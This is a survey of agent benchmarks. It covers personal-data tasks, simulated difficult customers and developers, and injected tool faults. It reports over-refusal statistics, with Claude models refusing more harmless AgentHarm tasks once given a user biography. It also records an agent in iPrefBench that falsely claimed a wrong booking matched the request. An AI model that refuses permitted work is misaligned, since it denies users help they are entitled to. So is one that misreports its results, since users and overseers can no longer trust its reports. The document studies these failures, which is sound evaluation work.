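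The 184 tasks are adapted from requests in an online community for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. One is to work out how much Scott usually tips for food delivery, and another is to work out whether he can afford both holidays he has booked. A language model checks each task against a list of requirements, averaging 6.5 per task.

| Model | Requirements met (%) | Tasks fully solved (%) |
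|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 42.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0 | 2.7 |

Success rates fell as tasks involved more applications. Opus 4.6 solved 66% of tasks that needed one application but 36% of those that needed seven or more. GPT-5.5 solved only 4.5% of tasks that needed seven or more.

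Most failures had little to do with understanding Scott. *MyPCBench* attributes 677 of 884 failed requirements to the agent stopping too early or never opening an application it needed, and only 31 to the agent making up a fact about him. Opus 4.6 solved 9 of the 11 tasks that asked about a habit, such as the one about tips. A strong model can usually work out a habit when the user asks about it directly, but it has more trouble noticing that a habit matters when the user doesn't mention it.

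### What to infer and what to ask

iPrefBench, which Ning and colleagues published in October 2026, combines a log, a phone full of data and a user who can answer questions. All 130 tasks come from one invented user, Jordan Avery. The agent starts with a log of 3,051 past events and operates a simulated iPhone whose 26 apps contain matching data. Avery's profile is hidden from the agent, but Claude Sonnet 5 uses it to play Avery.

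Ning and colleagues label each detail missing from a request as inferable, if the agent can work it out from the user's log, or ask-only, if only the user knows it. If Avery asks the agent to book "my usual restaurant" for tomorrow, the agent can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. The labels let the researchers tell when an agent guesses something it should have asked about, and when it asks about something it could have looked up.

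In one task, Avery wants a table for three at a nice Japanese restaurant at 7:30 the next evening, but the agent can learn the number of guests and the time only by asking. In the log, Avery always chooses a type of seat, and usually sits at the bar in restaurants like this. One agent found a suitable restaurant but kept the app's default of two guests, took the first free slot at 7:00 and left the seating open. It then confirmed the booking and said that everything matched the request, although the number of guests, the time and the seat were all wrong.

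Sonnet 5 also serves as the judge. For each task, it checks an average of about two criteria for actions and three for choices that depend on the user. The agent must meet all of them to succeed at the task. The judge agreed with human annotators on about 96% of criteria. Sonnet 5 was also one of the models tested, but a second judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave similar results.

| Model | Tasks fully right (%) | Actions (%) | User-dependent choices (%) | Inferable choices (%) | Ask-only choices (%) |
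|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 51.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 40.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 31.5 | 77.6 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0 | 79.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 29.4 |

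Every agent did worst on ask-only choices, mainly because it rarely asked questions. Opus 5 asked 46 in 130 tasks and obtained 44% of the ask-only details, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked 11 and obtained 11%. Some of the correct ask-only choices were probably lucky guesses. Kimi K3 obtained only 16% of these details by asking but got 39% of the choices right, even though Ning and colleagues tried to pick answers that differed from the apps' defaults.

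### From single choices to whole tasks

Opus 5 completed 91.6% of actions and got 69.4% of user-dependent choices right, but only 47.7% of its tasks were fully right. Whole-task success is so much lower because a single mistake fails the task. Suppose that a task has two actions and three choices, and that a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. The chance of getting all five right is then

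0.916² × 0.694³ ≈ 0.84 × 0.33 ≈ 0.28

or 28%. The real figure is higher, partly because mistakes cluster. An agent that misunderstands a task tends to get several things wrong in it, which leaves more of the other tasks free of mistakes. Even with perfect clustering, where the agent gets either all or none of the choices right in each task, success could not exceed 69.4%.

By the same calculation, Opus 5 would gain more from making better choices than from completing more actions. If it completed every action but chose no better than before, the 28% would rise only to 33%. If it chose as reliably as it completes actions, the figure would rise to 64%.

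### More questions and more history

Ning and colleagues found that agents did much better when they had to consider asking questions before starting a task. Sonnet 5 had to read the request and the log, then ask about anything important that the log didn't settle. Its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, which was higher than Opus 5's in the main test. Its score on ask-only choices rose from 42% to 82%. Qwen3.8-27B's success rate rose from 26% to 35%.

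The user also had more work to do. Sonnet 5 asked 1.4 questions per task, up from about one every four tasks. More than half of the details it asked for were in the log, irrelevant or already requested.

Differences between the simulated users probably explain much of why questions helped in iPrefBench while forced questions didn't help in PersonaCUABench, where users often invented their answers. Human reviewers checked 89 answers in iPrefBench and found that 86 were well grounded and answered exactly what the agent had asked. The gain in iPrefBench therefore depends on a user who knows what they want and says so clearly.

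An agent still has to ask the user about some details, however long the user's history is. With no log of past behaviour, Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the choices that could be inferred from the log right. With the 50 most relevant events, it got 63% right, and the full log brought no further improvement. As the log grew, the model asked about fewer of the details that only the user could supply, down from 34% to 21%. In its written reasoning, the model often considered asking the user, then settled on a guess based on past behaviour.

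### When the past is a poor guide

A user's habits don't always predict what they want now. In 11 of the iPrefBench tasks, the request contradicts a habit, as when someone who usually takes cheap rides asks for a premium one. In another 10, the habit has recently changed, and in 13 the usual choice is unavailable.

Changed habits are easy to miss in a long log. One task asks the agent to start recording Avery's "usual morning workout". The log contains many morning runs, followed by about two weeks of mostly bike rides. The agent wrongly started recording a run.

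When a request contradicted a habit or the habit had changed, agents completed about as many actions as usual but got fewer user-dependent choices right. When the usual choice was unavailable, they asked 2.3 times as many questions as usual, and every agent did better on choices that could be settled only by asking the user. This is probably because an out-of-stock notice appears on the screen, whereas agents have to spot a changed habit themselves. Even so, some agents kept trying to get the unavailable item, chose a substitute without asking or left the item out.

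These groups of tasks are small. Ning and colleagues also compared them with the average for the whole benchmark rather than with the same tasks without the conflict, so some of the differences could come from how hard the tasks were.

### A biography added to a safety benchmark

Information about a user can also affect whether an agent agrees to help. AgentHarm is a safety benchmark with 176 malicious tasks for agents and harmless counterparts. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on its tasks with no user biography, with a neutral one, and with the neutral one plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." The neutral biography describes a project coordinator who likes reading and films and sometimes travels. GPT-4o judged how much of each task the agent completed and whether it refused.

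Agents tended to complete less of the harmful tasks when they had a user biography. DeepSeek 3.2's score fell from 38.9% with no biography to 32.1% with the neutral one and 29.2% with the disclosure. In the same conditions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 51.8%, 46.9% and 45.1%.

Several models also refused harmless tasks more often. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% with no biography, 38.1% with the neutral one and 46.0% with the disclosure. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3%, 27.8% and 32.4%. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2 still refused almost none.

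Much of the change came from the neutral biography. Adding the disclosure to it had no statistically significant effect on any model, for either harmful or harmless tasks, after correction for multiple tests. Without correction, eight independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one false positive. The disclosure raised Opus 4.5's refusals of harmless tasks by 8 points, for example, but correction raised the p-value from 0.013 to 0.10.

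A small effect is still plausible because the disclosure lowered all eight models' scores on harmless tasks, by about 3 points on average. Yildirim suggests that models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability, or that its wording may trigger a safety filter. In a smaller test with three models, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. Adding an adversarial prompt to the harmful tasks made the effects of the biographies less consistent across models.

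It is less clear why a neutral biography would make an agent refuse harmless work. Both biographies came with an extra line introducing the task, and the wording of that line may have contributed to the refusals. The effect could also be smaller on everyday requests, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are unusual. Opus 4.5 refused more than a quarter of them even without a biography.

### Tidy preferences and private data

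Simulated users' preferences may be too consistent. In Persona2Web, GPT-4o generated each user's preferences and then behaviour to match them, with changes or cancellations in about 10% of the record. In iPrefBench, reviewers edited the data wherever the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed. Real histories include gifts, purchases for a partner and habits that people are trying to break. MyPCBench includes deliberate contradictions, but they test whether an agent reads all the relevant records, not whether it can handle a user with mixed preferences.

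Clear-cut preferences can raise or lower scores. They make inference easier, so Opus 5 would probably get fewer than 76% of inferable choices right with a real person's log. But they can also lower scores, because each choice has only one correct answer, while a real person might be happy with either of two restaurants. Mixed evidence would also make it less clear when an agent should infer a preference and when it should ask. A careful agent would sometimes check a preference that iPrefBench treats as settled, and the benchmark would count the question as unnecessary. The finding that agents ask too little is more robust, because it concerns details that the log doesn't contain.

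*PersonaTrail* (2026) uses detailed records of browsing on real websites. This makes the histories more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee that the preferences are those of a real person. In its tests, existing agents with memory systems struggled because they discarded details of past visits and signs of what the user preferred.

Using real people's data would address this objection but reduce their privacy. A log like Avery's would reveal someone's finances, health and movements, and it would include messages from friends and colleagues who had not agreed to take part. Other researchers would need the data to reproduce the results, and nobody could reliably withdraw it once it was public. Even shopping records can let a language model guess a buyer's age and occupation, as one did for PersonalWAB.

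Removing the sensitive parts would make the data safer but the test less complete, since Yildirim's results suggest that personal information can change what an agent does. *MyPCBench* acknowledges that its fictional persona is deliberately low in sensitivity, so the benchmark can't show how agents behave with highly sensitive data. A company could test agents privately on the data of consenting users and publish only the scores, but outsiders couldn't check them.

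## Simulated users who are impatient, unclear or change their minds

An agent that knows a customer's habits can still fail when the customer loses patience, goes off topic or stops mid-sentence. The simulated customers in τ-bench are usually patient and articulate. To test how much this matters, researchers have replaced them with less cooperative ones while keeping the same tasks, tools and checker. The answer key usually needs no changes, because a rude customer should get the same refund as a polite one.

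Reported performance losses range from about 3 percentage points to 20%. Much of this variation comes from how each team simulates difficult customers, and it is unclear how closely any of these simulations resemble real customers.

### Adding one bad habit at a time

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) took four kinds of uncooperative behaviour from marketing research and from logs of real conversations with language models. They added each one to the simulated customer in τ-bench and MultiWOZ, an older collection of dialogues about booking trains, taxis, restaurants and places to stay.

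A model playing a difficult customer may leave out what the customer wants, and then no agent could complete the task. Shim and colleagues therefore split each customer's goal into separate pieces of information. GPT-4.1-mini plays the customer, and a tracker records which pieces the agent has received. The customer can't end the conversation until it has mentioned them all. For example, if a message breaks off before giving the number of passengers, the tracker marks that detail as unsent and the customer gives it later. A final check looks for missing details in the whole conversation, and the researchers rerun any that fail.

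The impatient customer may lose its temper when the agent reports a failure, or when the agent still hasn't finished after receiving everything it needs. The chance starts at 50% and rises by 10 points each time, and a customer who gets angry stays angry.

Five agents attempted each of 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 MultiWOZ tasks four times. They were GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, two Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 70B, all now superseded. With a cooperative customer, they averaged 30% on τ-bench and 61% on MultiWOZ.

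| Behaviour | What the customer does | Average drop on τ-bench (points) | Average drop on MultiWOZ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable services | Also asks for things the tools can't do, such as reserving a window seat | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Tangents | Brings up unrelated subjects and complains if the agent ignores them | 7.0 | 14.4 |
| Impatience | Gets angry about failures and delays | 2.9 | 5.9 |
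| Incomplete messages | Sends very short or cut-off messages | 1.9 | 11.5 |

Simulated customers who were impatient or sent incomplete messages barely lowered the τ-bench score of the strongest agent, GPT-4.1-mini. But its score fell from 45.5% to 39.5% when the customer went off on tangents, and to 33.8% when the customer was also impatient.

Agents are clearly responsible for some of these failures. On MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how each booking function works, cut-off messages led them to invent inputs that the functions don't accept. Other failures depend on the harness, which stops every attempt after 30 steps. Agents apologised much more to angry customers, and GPT-4.1-nano often ran out of steps while dealing with users' complaints that their small talk was ignored. Shim and colleagues consider 30 steps enough for these tasks, but a higher limit might have reduced the drop.

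They also tried the simpler method of describing the bad behaviour in the customer's prompt. When the prompt described two behaviours, GPT-4.1-mini scored between 39% and 45% on τ-bench, no worse than the 39% it scored with a cooperative customer built the same way. So prompting a model to behave badly doesn't guarantee that the customer will be harder to serve. But the more elaborate simulator was not much more convincing. Nine annotators compared pairs of conversations and preferred it about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

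### Turning up a trait

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents TraitBasis, a method for giving simulated customers traits such as impatience or incoherence. The language model that plays the customer represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. TraitBasis finds directions in the space of activations that correspond to these traits. Pushing the activations along one of these directions makes the simulated customer show more of that trait, without any retraining. Testers can choose how hard to push and can combine several traits.

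He and colleagues applied this to an extended τ-bench that also covers telecom and telehealth. The performance of leading models fell by 4% to 20% on average.

Testers can adjust the strength to find the point at which an agent starts to fail. But the strength has no natural unit, so they still need data from real customers to know which strength is typical. The method also requires access to the internal workings of the model that plays the customer, so most commercial models can't be used for that role, though they can still be used as the agent.

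### Profiles taken from real conversations

In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid exaggeration by copying real people. They extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. For each person, GPT-4o wrote up to 15 commands for the simulator, such as using "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation. Where possible, the commands come with examples from that person's messages, which are meant to show the simulator how strongly to apply each command.

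To test the profiles, Zhu and colleagues simulated 600 of the original conversations and asked GPT-4o whether each simulated user matched the real one on five aspects of behaviour. The match rate rose from 24% without a profile to 45% with one. For language style it rose from 6% to 26%, so even with a profile most simulated users didn't write like the person they were copying.

Zhu and colleagues then ran τ-bench with GPT-4.1 as the agent and six models as the customer. Some of the original τ-bench briefs include directions such as "You are extremely distraught." The researchers tested the original briefs, those briefs without these directions, and the stripped briefs with a randomly chosen real profile added.

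| Model playing the customer | Effect of adding a profile, airline (points) | Effect of adding a profile, retail (points) | Effect of removing directions, retail (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −8.7 | −3.2 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | −2.0 | +5.7 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5 | −3.3 | −5.6 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | −10.0 | −6.1 | +5.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +7.3 | −15.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −2.7 | +3.5 | +7.0 |
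| Average | −3.2 | −3.5 | +7.0 |

With only six customer models and results that vary this much between them, each average of about 3 points has a standard error of 2.5 to 3 points, so neither is clearly different from zero. The results for gpt-oss-20b are hard to explain. According to Zhu and colleagues, this model ignores the part of the prompt that contains the profile, yet adding a profile coincided with two of the largest changes in the table. Without gpt-oss-20b, the average drop is 5.3 points for airline tasks and 1.1 for retail.

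Zhu and colleagues blame the low scores with the original briefs on "Directive Amplification", the tendency of models to overact. When told to be distraught, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote "I'm really upset right now." The same benchmark can therefore be harder with one customer model than with another. But overacting can't explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o hardly overacted and still produced the largest gain when the directions were removed from the briefs. Removing them may also have made some of the tasks easier.

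The profiles caused some failures that were not entirely the agent's fault. In one airline task, the simulated customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. A customer with a hesitant profile instead agreed to cancel at the first offer, and the agent failed the task because it cancelled as told. In another task, the customer wanted to cancel two specific reservations. A customer with a terse profile wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. The agent was partly at fault here because it should have asked which ones. Shim and colleagues' tracker is designed to prevent such gaps between the task's instructions and what the simulated customer says.

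### Why the drops differ so much

Part of the variation comes only from how the results are reported. Shim and colleagues report a 29% average drop when users go off on tangents, but that figure is relative, and on τ-bench it corresponds to only 7 percentage points.

The larger drops also come from customers who behave badly more often. Most habits in a real profile, such as writing in lowercase or leaving out full stops, remove no information, and RealSWE found that casual wording alone had little effect on coding agents. Shim and colleagues' customer, by contrast, stays angry for the rest of the conversation. Real people seem to show anger less often. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had people play τ-bench customers, and only about 1% of messages in a sample of 50 tasks contained words of frustration. Those people had no money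 at stake, however, so real customers may well be angrier.

The choice of tasks can increase the drop further. In *ECom-Bench* (2025), which tests customer-service agents for online shops, GPT-4o succeeded 58% of the time with a calm, patient and clear customer and 40% with an angry, impatient and vague one. Vagueness alone lowered the success rate by 13 points and anger alone by only 3. But the test used 20 tasks chosen because the customer's persona strongly affected them, so the average drop over all tasks would probably be smaller.

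### Goals that change during the conversation

Customers also change what they want. *AgentChangeBench*, by Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), has 315 tasks in banking, retail and airline service, and 164 of them reuse templates from τ²-bench. Each task lists the customer's goals in order, such as proving their identity to a bank, asking about recent transactions and then disputing one. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after about four messages on the same subject, after a useful answer, or when the agent asks if there is anything else. It has one of five personas, from polite and methodical to suspicious.

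Rana and colleagues count a change of goal as "recovered" if the agent acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer to a human, whether or not it achieves that goal. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still had a higher task score than GPT-4o, 70% against 60%. That score gives partial credit for taking correct actions, following the rules and communicating well.

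The benchmark also counted 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls on the new retail tasks as redundant. This figure may be too high, because the rule penalises both exact repeats and calling the same function more than twice in a batch, which might be reasonable when a customer has several orders.

The new tasks were harder than those adapted from τ²-bench, but the tasks themselves also differed, so it is unclear how much of the added difficulty came from the changing goals. Changes by real customers may be harder to notice, because the simulated customer often announces its own.

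### Developers who guess the wrong cause

In the coding benchmark UserSWE, a simulated developer replies after each attempt. Wu and colleagues based the developer's behaviour on 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant. They classified each message by whether it described the problem clearly or vaguely, and by whether the developer suggested no cause, suggested the right one, guessed tentatively at a wrong one or insisted on a wrong one, which gives eight personas. Before the test, they draw a sequence of personas for each task, using the rates at which real developers switched between them, and every agent faces the same sequence.

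Many benchmarks assume a developer who is always clear and right about the cause of the problem. Only 19% of the real sessions that changed code began with such a developer. Among those with at least five turns on one issue, the developer stayed clear and right for all five in fewer than 3%.

Wu and colleagues ran four agents on 50 tasks with both kinds of developer and scored each run by how quickly the agent succeeded. With a limit of K turns, an agent that solves the task on turn k scores (K + 1 − k)/K, and an agent that fails scores 0. For example, with a limit of five turns, an agent that succeeds on the second turn scores 0.8.

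| Agent | Always clear and correct | Realistic sequence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.688 | 0.668 | −0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.656 | 0.580 | −0.076 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.628 | 0.562 | −0.066 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.428 | 0.470 | +0.042 |

The average loss was only 0.03, and one agent did better with the less helpful developer. The number of turns mattered more. Across all 72 tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most on the first turn, with 23, while GPT-6 Astra solved 9. By the eighth turn, GPT-6 Astra had solved the most, with 59, one more than Claude Opus 5.

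*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) gives its simulated developer one fixed persona, modelled on the "Expert Nitpicker" users in SWE-chat, who care about exact details and add requirements as they go. The simulated developer can inspect the agent's files before replying. *SWE-Together* (2026) rebuilds recorded sessions with a simulated user, who raises the original user's later requests when the new conversation reaches a suitable point. The benchmark measures how much the user had to correct the agent separately from whether the final code works, because two agents can reach the same result with very different amounts of help.

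### People in place of the simulated customer

Two studies from 2026 tested simulated customers by asking people to play the same roles. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first changed only the model that played the τ-bench retail customer. The agent was always GPT-4o, and its success rate ranged from 67% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 76% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point range is larger than most drops that researchers attribute to difficult users.

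They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. They chose 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on the share of five simulated runs in which the agent succeeded (from 0% to 100%). The simulated average over the 18 tasks is therefore 50% by design. With American participants, the agent's success rate was 45%.

An average can hide errors in opposite directions, so the study also calculates a calibration error:

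calibration error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated customers at that level, and wᵢ is the level's share of the human conversations. If the simulated success rate is 20 points too high on half the tasks and 20 points too low on the other half, the averages agree but the calibration error is 20 points.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error (points) | Success with people (%) |
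|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0 |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2 |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5 |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7 |

The gap between the two American groups was widest among people over 55 (52% versus 33%), though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall difference between these dialect groups remained significant after controlling for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between countries were not significant.

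Some of the calibration error comes from the method. The same five runs determine both a task's difficulty level and its simulated success rate, so a task that failed all five times partly through bad luck counts as impossible. People would do better than that even if the simulation were perfect. This can't explain why the error differs between groups, because every group is compared with the same simulated runs.

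In the larger study, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 τ-bench airline and retail tasks, with three people attempting each task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. They compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one. It did worse with four models trained to imitate users or sound human, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models were bad at following the task instructions.

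People were much terser than the simulators. Of their messages, 29% had three words or fewer and 15% included a polite word such as "please", compared with 1% and 49% of GPT-4o's. In one return request, a person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode. The simulated user, GPT-4o, answered in full sentences and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person needed eight turns, compared with three for GPT-4o.

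These studies don't measure performance with real customers either. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human participants and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those in simulation. A participant who overlooks a line of the brief fails the task, but real customers don't work from a brief. Agents might therefore do better with real customers than with these participants, although real customers may lack the order numbers and clear goals that a brief provides.

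### Whether models stay in character

Any persona test also assumes that the model acts like the person in its prompt. *AgentPersonaBench*, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), tests this assumption with 2,460 tasks. Each prompt contains a profile with hundreds of details, and the trait that matters is one of them. For example, a model might have to order dinner as someone whose profile includes a vegan diet, with no reminder in the task. The tasks use questionnaires, chats, websites and desktop applications. In the chats, the model plays a user whose assistant keeps suggesting things the persona would refuse, such as salmon for a vegan.

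Gemini 3.8 Flash did best of the 20 models, acting in character in 85% of tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, which plays the users in PersonaCUABench, did so in 64%. Scores for consistency were lower. Of the 140 scenarios that existed in all four forms, GPT-6 Astra passed all four forms in 64% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 38%.

Weaker models were more likely to give in during a chat. In the matched scenarios, GPT-6 Astra did about equally well in questionnaires and chats, but GPT-5.6 Luna did 16 points worse in chats. A simulated customer that gives in too easily can make an agent look more persuasive or helpful than it is.

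Huang and colleagues also found lower pass rates when a task tested three traits at once. GPT-6 Luna's rate fell from 74% to 46%. This drop could happen even if the traits don't interfere with each other, because a single slip fails the whole task, as in iPrefBench. A model with an independent 74% chance of keeping each trait would keep all three about 41% of the time.

A simulated user can also stay in character without behaving like a real person. For example, a model playing a vegan could refuse every meat dish but write longer and more polite messages than a real vegan would.

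### Which results survive, and what calibration can repair

The most reliable findings are specific failures in conversations where the user gave all the necessary information. If an agent invents an input for a booking function after a cut-off message, it has a weakness, even if such customers are rare. The evidence that cooperative simulators make tasks easier is also fairly strong, at least for τ-bench, because most of the 31 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study had this effect. But the size of a drop depends heavily on who plays the user and how, so a 3-point or 20% drop in a benchmark does not predict the drop in a real service.

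It is less clear whether simulators rank agents correctly, because each of the two human studies used only one agent. Large differences between agents, such as 23 tasks against 9 on the first turn of UserSWE, are less likely to depend on the simulator than small ones, such as the one-task lead on the eighth turn.

Calibrating a simulator against people can correct its overall difficulty. Zhou and colleagues used a similar calibration error and found that it was 8.1 points even between different groups of people. GPT-4o came close to this with 9.6, despite its unnatural politeness, while the newer GPT-5.1 had 17.2. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a small model trained to simulate users had an error of 6.9, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5. Training can therefore make a simulator's success rates match people's about as closely as those of different groups of people match each other.

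Making a simulator sound more human doesn't necessarily make its results more realistic. Zhou and colleagues told a GPT-5-mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. The simulator became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) also found that personas can make simulated users behave more like people while their results match people's less well.

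Stress tests would be more useful for prediction with data on how often each behaviour occurs. When all the simulated τ-bench customers go off on tangents, as in Shim and colleagues' test, the average success rate falls by about 7 points. If only one in ten did, it would fall by about 0.7 points. UserSWE already uses measured frequencies for developers, though only from one company's assistant. Simulated users also need to react realistically to bad service. For Google Research's *ConvApparel*, people talked to either a helpful agent or a deliberately unhelpful one, so simulators' reactions to each can be compared with theirs.

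A simulator calibrated on one population may still be wrong for another, as the dialect results suggest. Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning a simulator on one set of human conversations and testing it on another. They also suggest having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, to check whether the ranking of agents stays the same.

The calibration error compares success rates as the checker measures them, so a low error doesn't show that the checker is right, and people often disagree with it. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people who had played the customers considered 71% of the failed conversations successful, and a third of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. A simulator could therefore match people's success rates perfectly and still provide little information about whether customers got what they wanted.

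## Faults in tools, networks and data

In the tests with difficult customers described so far, the tools worked correctly, so an agent that looked up an order got the right one. To test how agents perform when tools malfunction, researchers use fault injection, a method from software engineering. They intercept what passes between the agent and its environment and alter some of it according to a rule, leaving the task and the checker unchanged.

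### How fault injection works

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) uses the method in a simple form. The tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which agents call Python functions that simulate a file system, a travel agency, a trading account and similar services. Kraishan put a layer of code between the agent and these functions. In each faulted run, the layer interferes once, about halfway through the task or earlier, in one of four ways:

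- It returns a timeout error.
- It reports that a tool is no longer available.
- It rejects a call as if someone had renamed one of the inputs.
- It lets the call succeed but returns a wrong value in the right format, such as a number that is 20% to 60% off.

The wrong value affects only what the agent reads, while the simulated system behind it stays correct.

Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 tasks, each with and without extended reasoning. A run counted as recovered if it left the system in the same final state as a clean run, one without faults, by the same model. But agents act partly at random, so even two clean runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, a renamed input or a wrong value, runs matched about 60% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the match rate, to 39.9%. All four faults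 would have looked harmful without a second clean run for comparison. With only 24 tasks, however, the study could have missed a real drop of a few percentage points.

### Ten kinds of noise

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published AgentNoiseBench, designed to cover more kinds of problems. They studied logs of real conversations between users and agents and chose problems that were both common and harmful. In their example, an airline passenger asks how many suitcases a reservation allows. The true record shows an economy ticket with one bag.

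| Source | Noise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ambiguous | Doesn't mention the reservation |
| User | Inconsistent | Thinks the limit is either one or three |
| User | Redundant | Repeats the question within one message |
| User | Topic drift | Also asks about meals and aisle seats |
| User | Boundary probing | Asks about avoiding the fee for an extra suitcase |
| Tool | Execution failure | "Service unavailable" error |
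| Tool | Incomplete | Record lacks the cabin class |
| Tool | Erroneous | Record shows first class and three bags |
| Tool | Misleading | Note says that similar passengers often bring extra bags free |
| Tool | Redundant | Record includes log numbers and extra timestamps |

A language model, the noise generator, rewrites the user's messages or the tools' output. Wang and colleagues don't retrain this model. They adjust only its instructions, θ, so that it does as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3:

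θ* = arg max L_deg(A_ref, G(x; θ)), subject to I_solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is the original message or tool output, G(x; θ) is the altered version, and L_deg is the loss in performance of the reference agent, A_ref. I_solvable is 1 if an agent can still complete the task. The search finds the instructions, θ*, that cause the most failures without making the task impossible. The same instructions are then used for every model tested.

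The solvability condition matters most for erroneous output. If the reservation system wrongly returns a baggage allowance of three bags, an agent can give the right answer only if a second call or another tool returns the correct allowance.

Wang and colleagues also propose a stricter definition of success, which requires both a right outcome and a valid path:

score = I_task × I_step(s₁) × I_step(s₂) × … × I_step(s_T)

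I_task is 1 if the final result is correct. Each I_step is 1 if the agent's behaviour at that step is sound and fits the task. One bad step makes the product 0, so an agent gets no credit for reaching the right result by luck. But read literally, the formula also gives a 0 to an agent that believes a false record, then notices a contradiction and corrects itself, which most operators would welcome.

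### What the noise did

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models on three kinds of task. They sampled a quarter of the tasks in τ²-bench and in VitaBench, which simulates food delivery, in-store services and travel booking, and used 500 search questions that require facts from several sources. They added only tool noise to the search questions, because these involve no conversation with a user. Each model attempted each task four times.

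The average relative loss was 20.8%. It was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on the search questions. On τ²-bench, tool noise lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.81 to 0.61, while user noise lowered it only to 0.72.

Tool noise lowered every model's performance on τ²-bench more than user noise did. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what a user meant, but has no way other than its tools to find out what a database contains. They acknowledge that the simulated user is hard to control, so the user noise may have been weaker than they intended.

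They report that execution failures were the most harmful type of tool noise, reducing the average score to 0.31. The results for GPT-5.2 show that this depends on the service:

| Service | Clean (%) | Failure (%) | Incomplete (%) | Erroneous (%) | Misleading (%) | Redundant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2 | 66.7 | 68.8 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Delivery | 62.1 | 28.7 | 56.3 | 48.6 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
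| In-store | 65.0 | 54.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 |
| Retail | 73.2 | 34.8 | 40.8 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 66.7 |

On the user side, the paper reports that contradictions did the most damage and ambiguity did little. The detailed results don't fully support this, because in the retail tests, ambiguity lowered the scores of all 17 models more than contradiction did. Some of the detailed figures are also suspicious. With redundant tool output, each of the 16 models in the in-store tests has exactly the same score as it does without noise, and the same happens with boundary probing in the airline tests. Separate runs would almost never produce so many exact matches. The overall losses are therefore better evidence than the comparison between types of noise.

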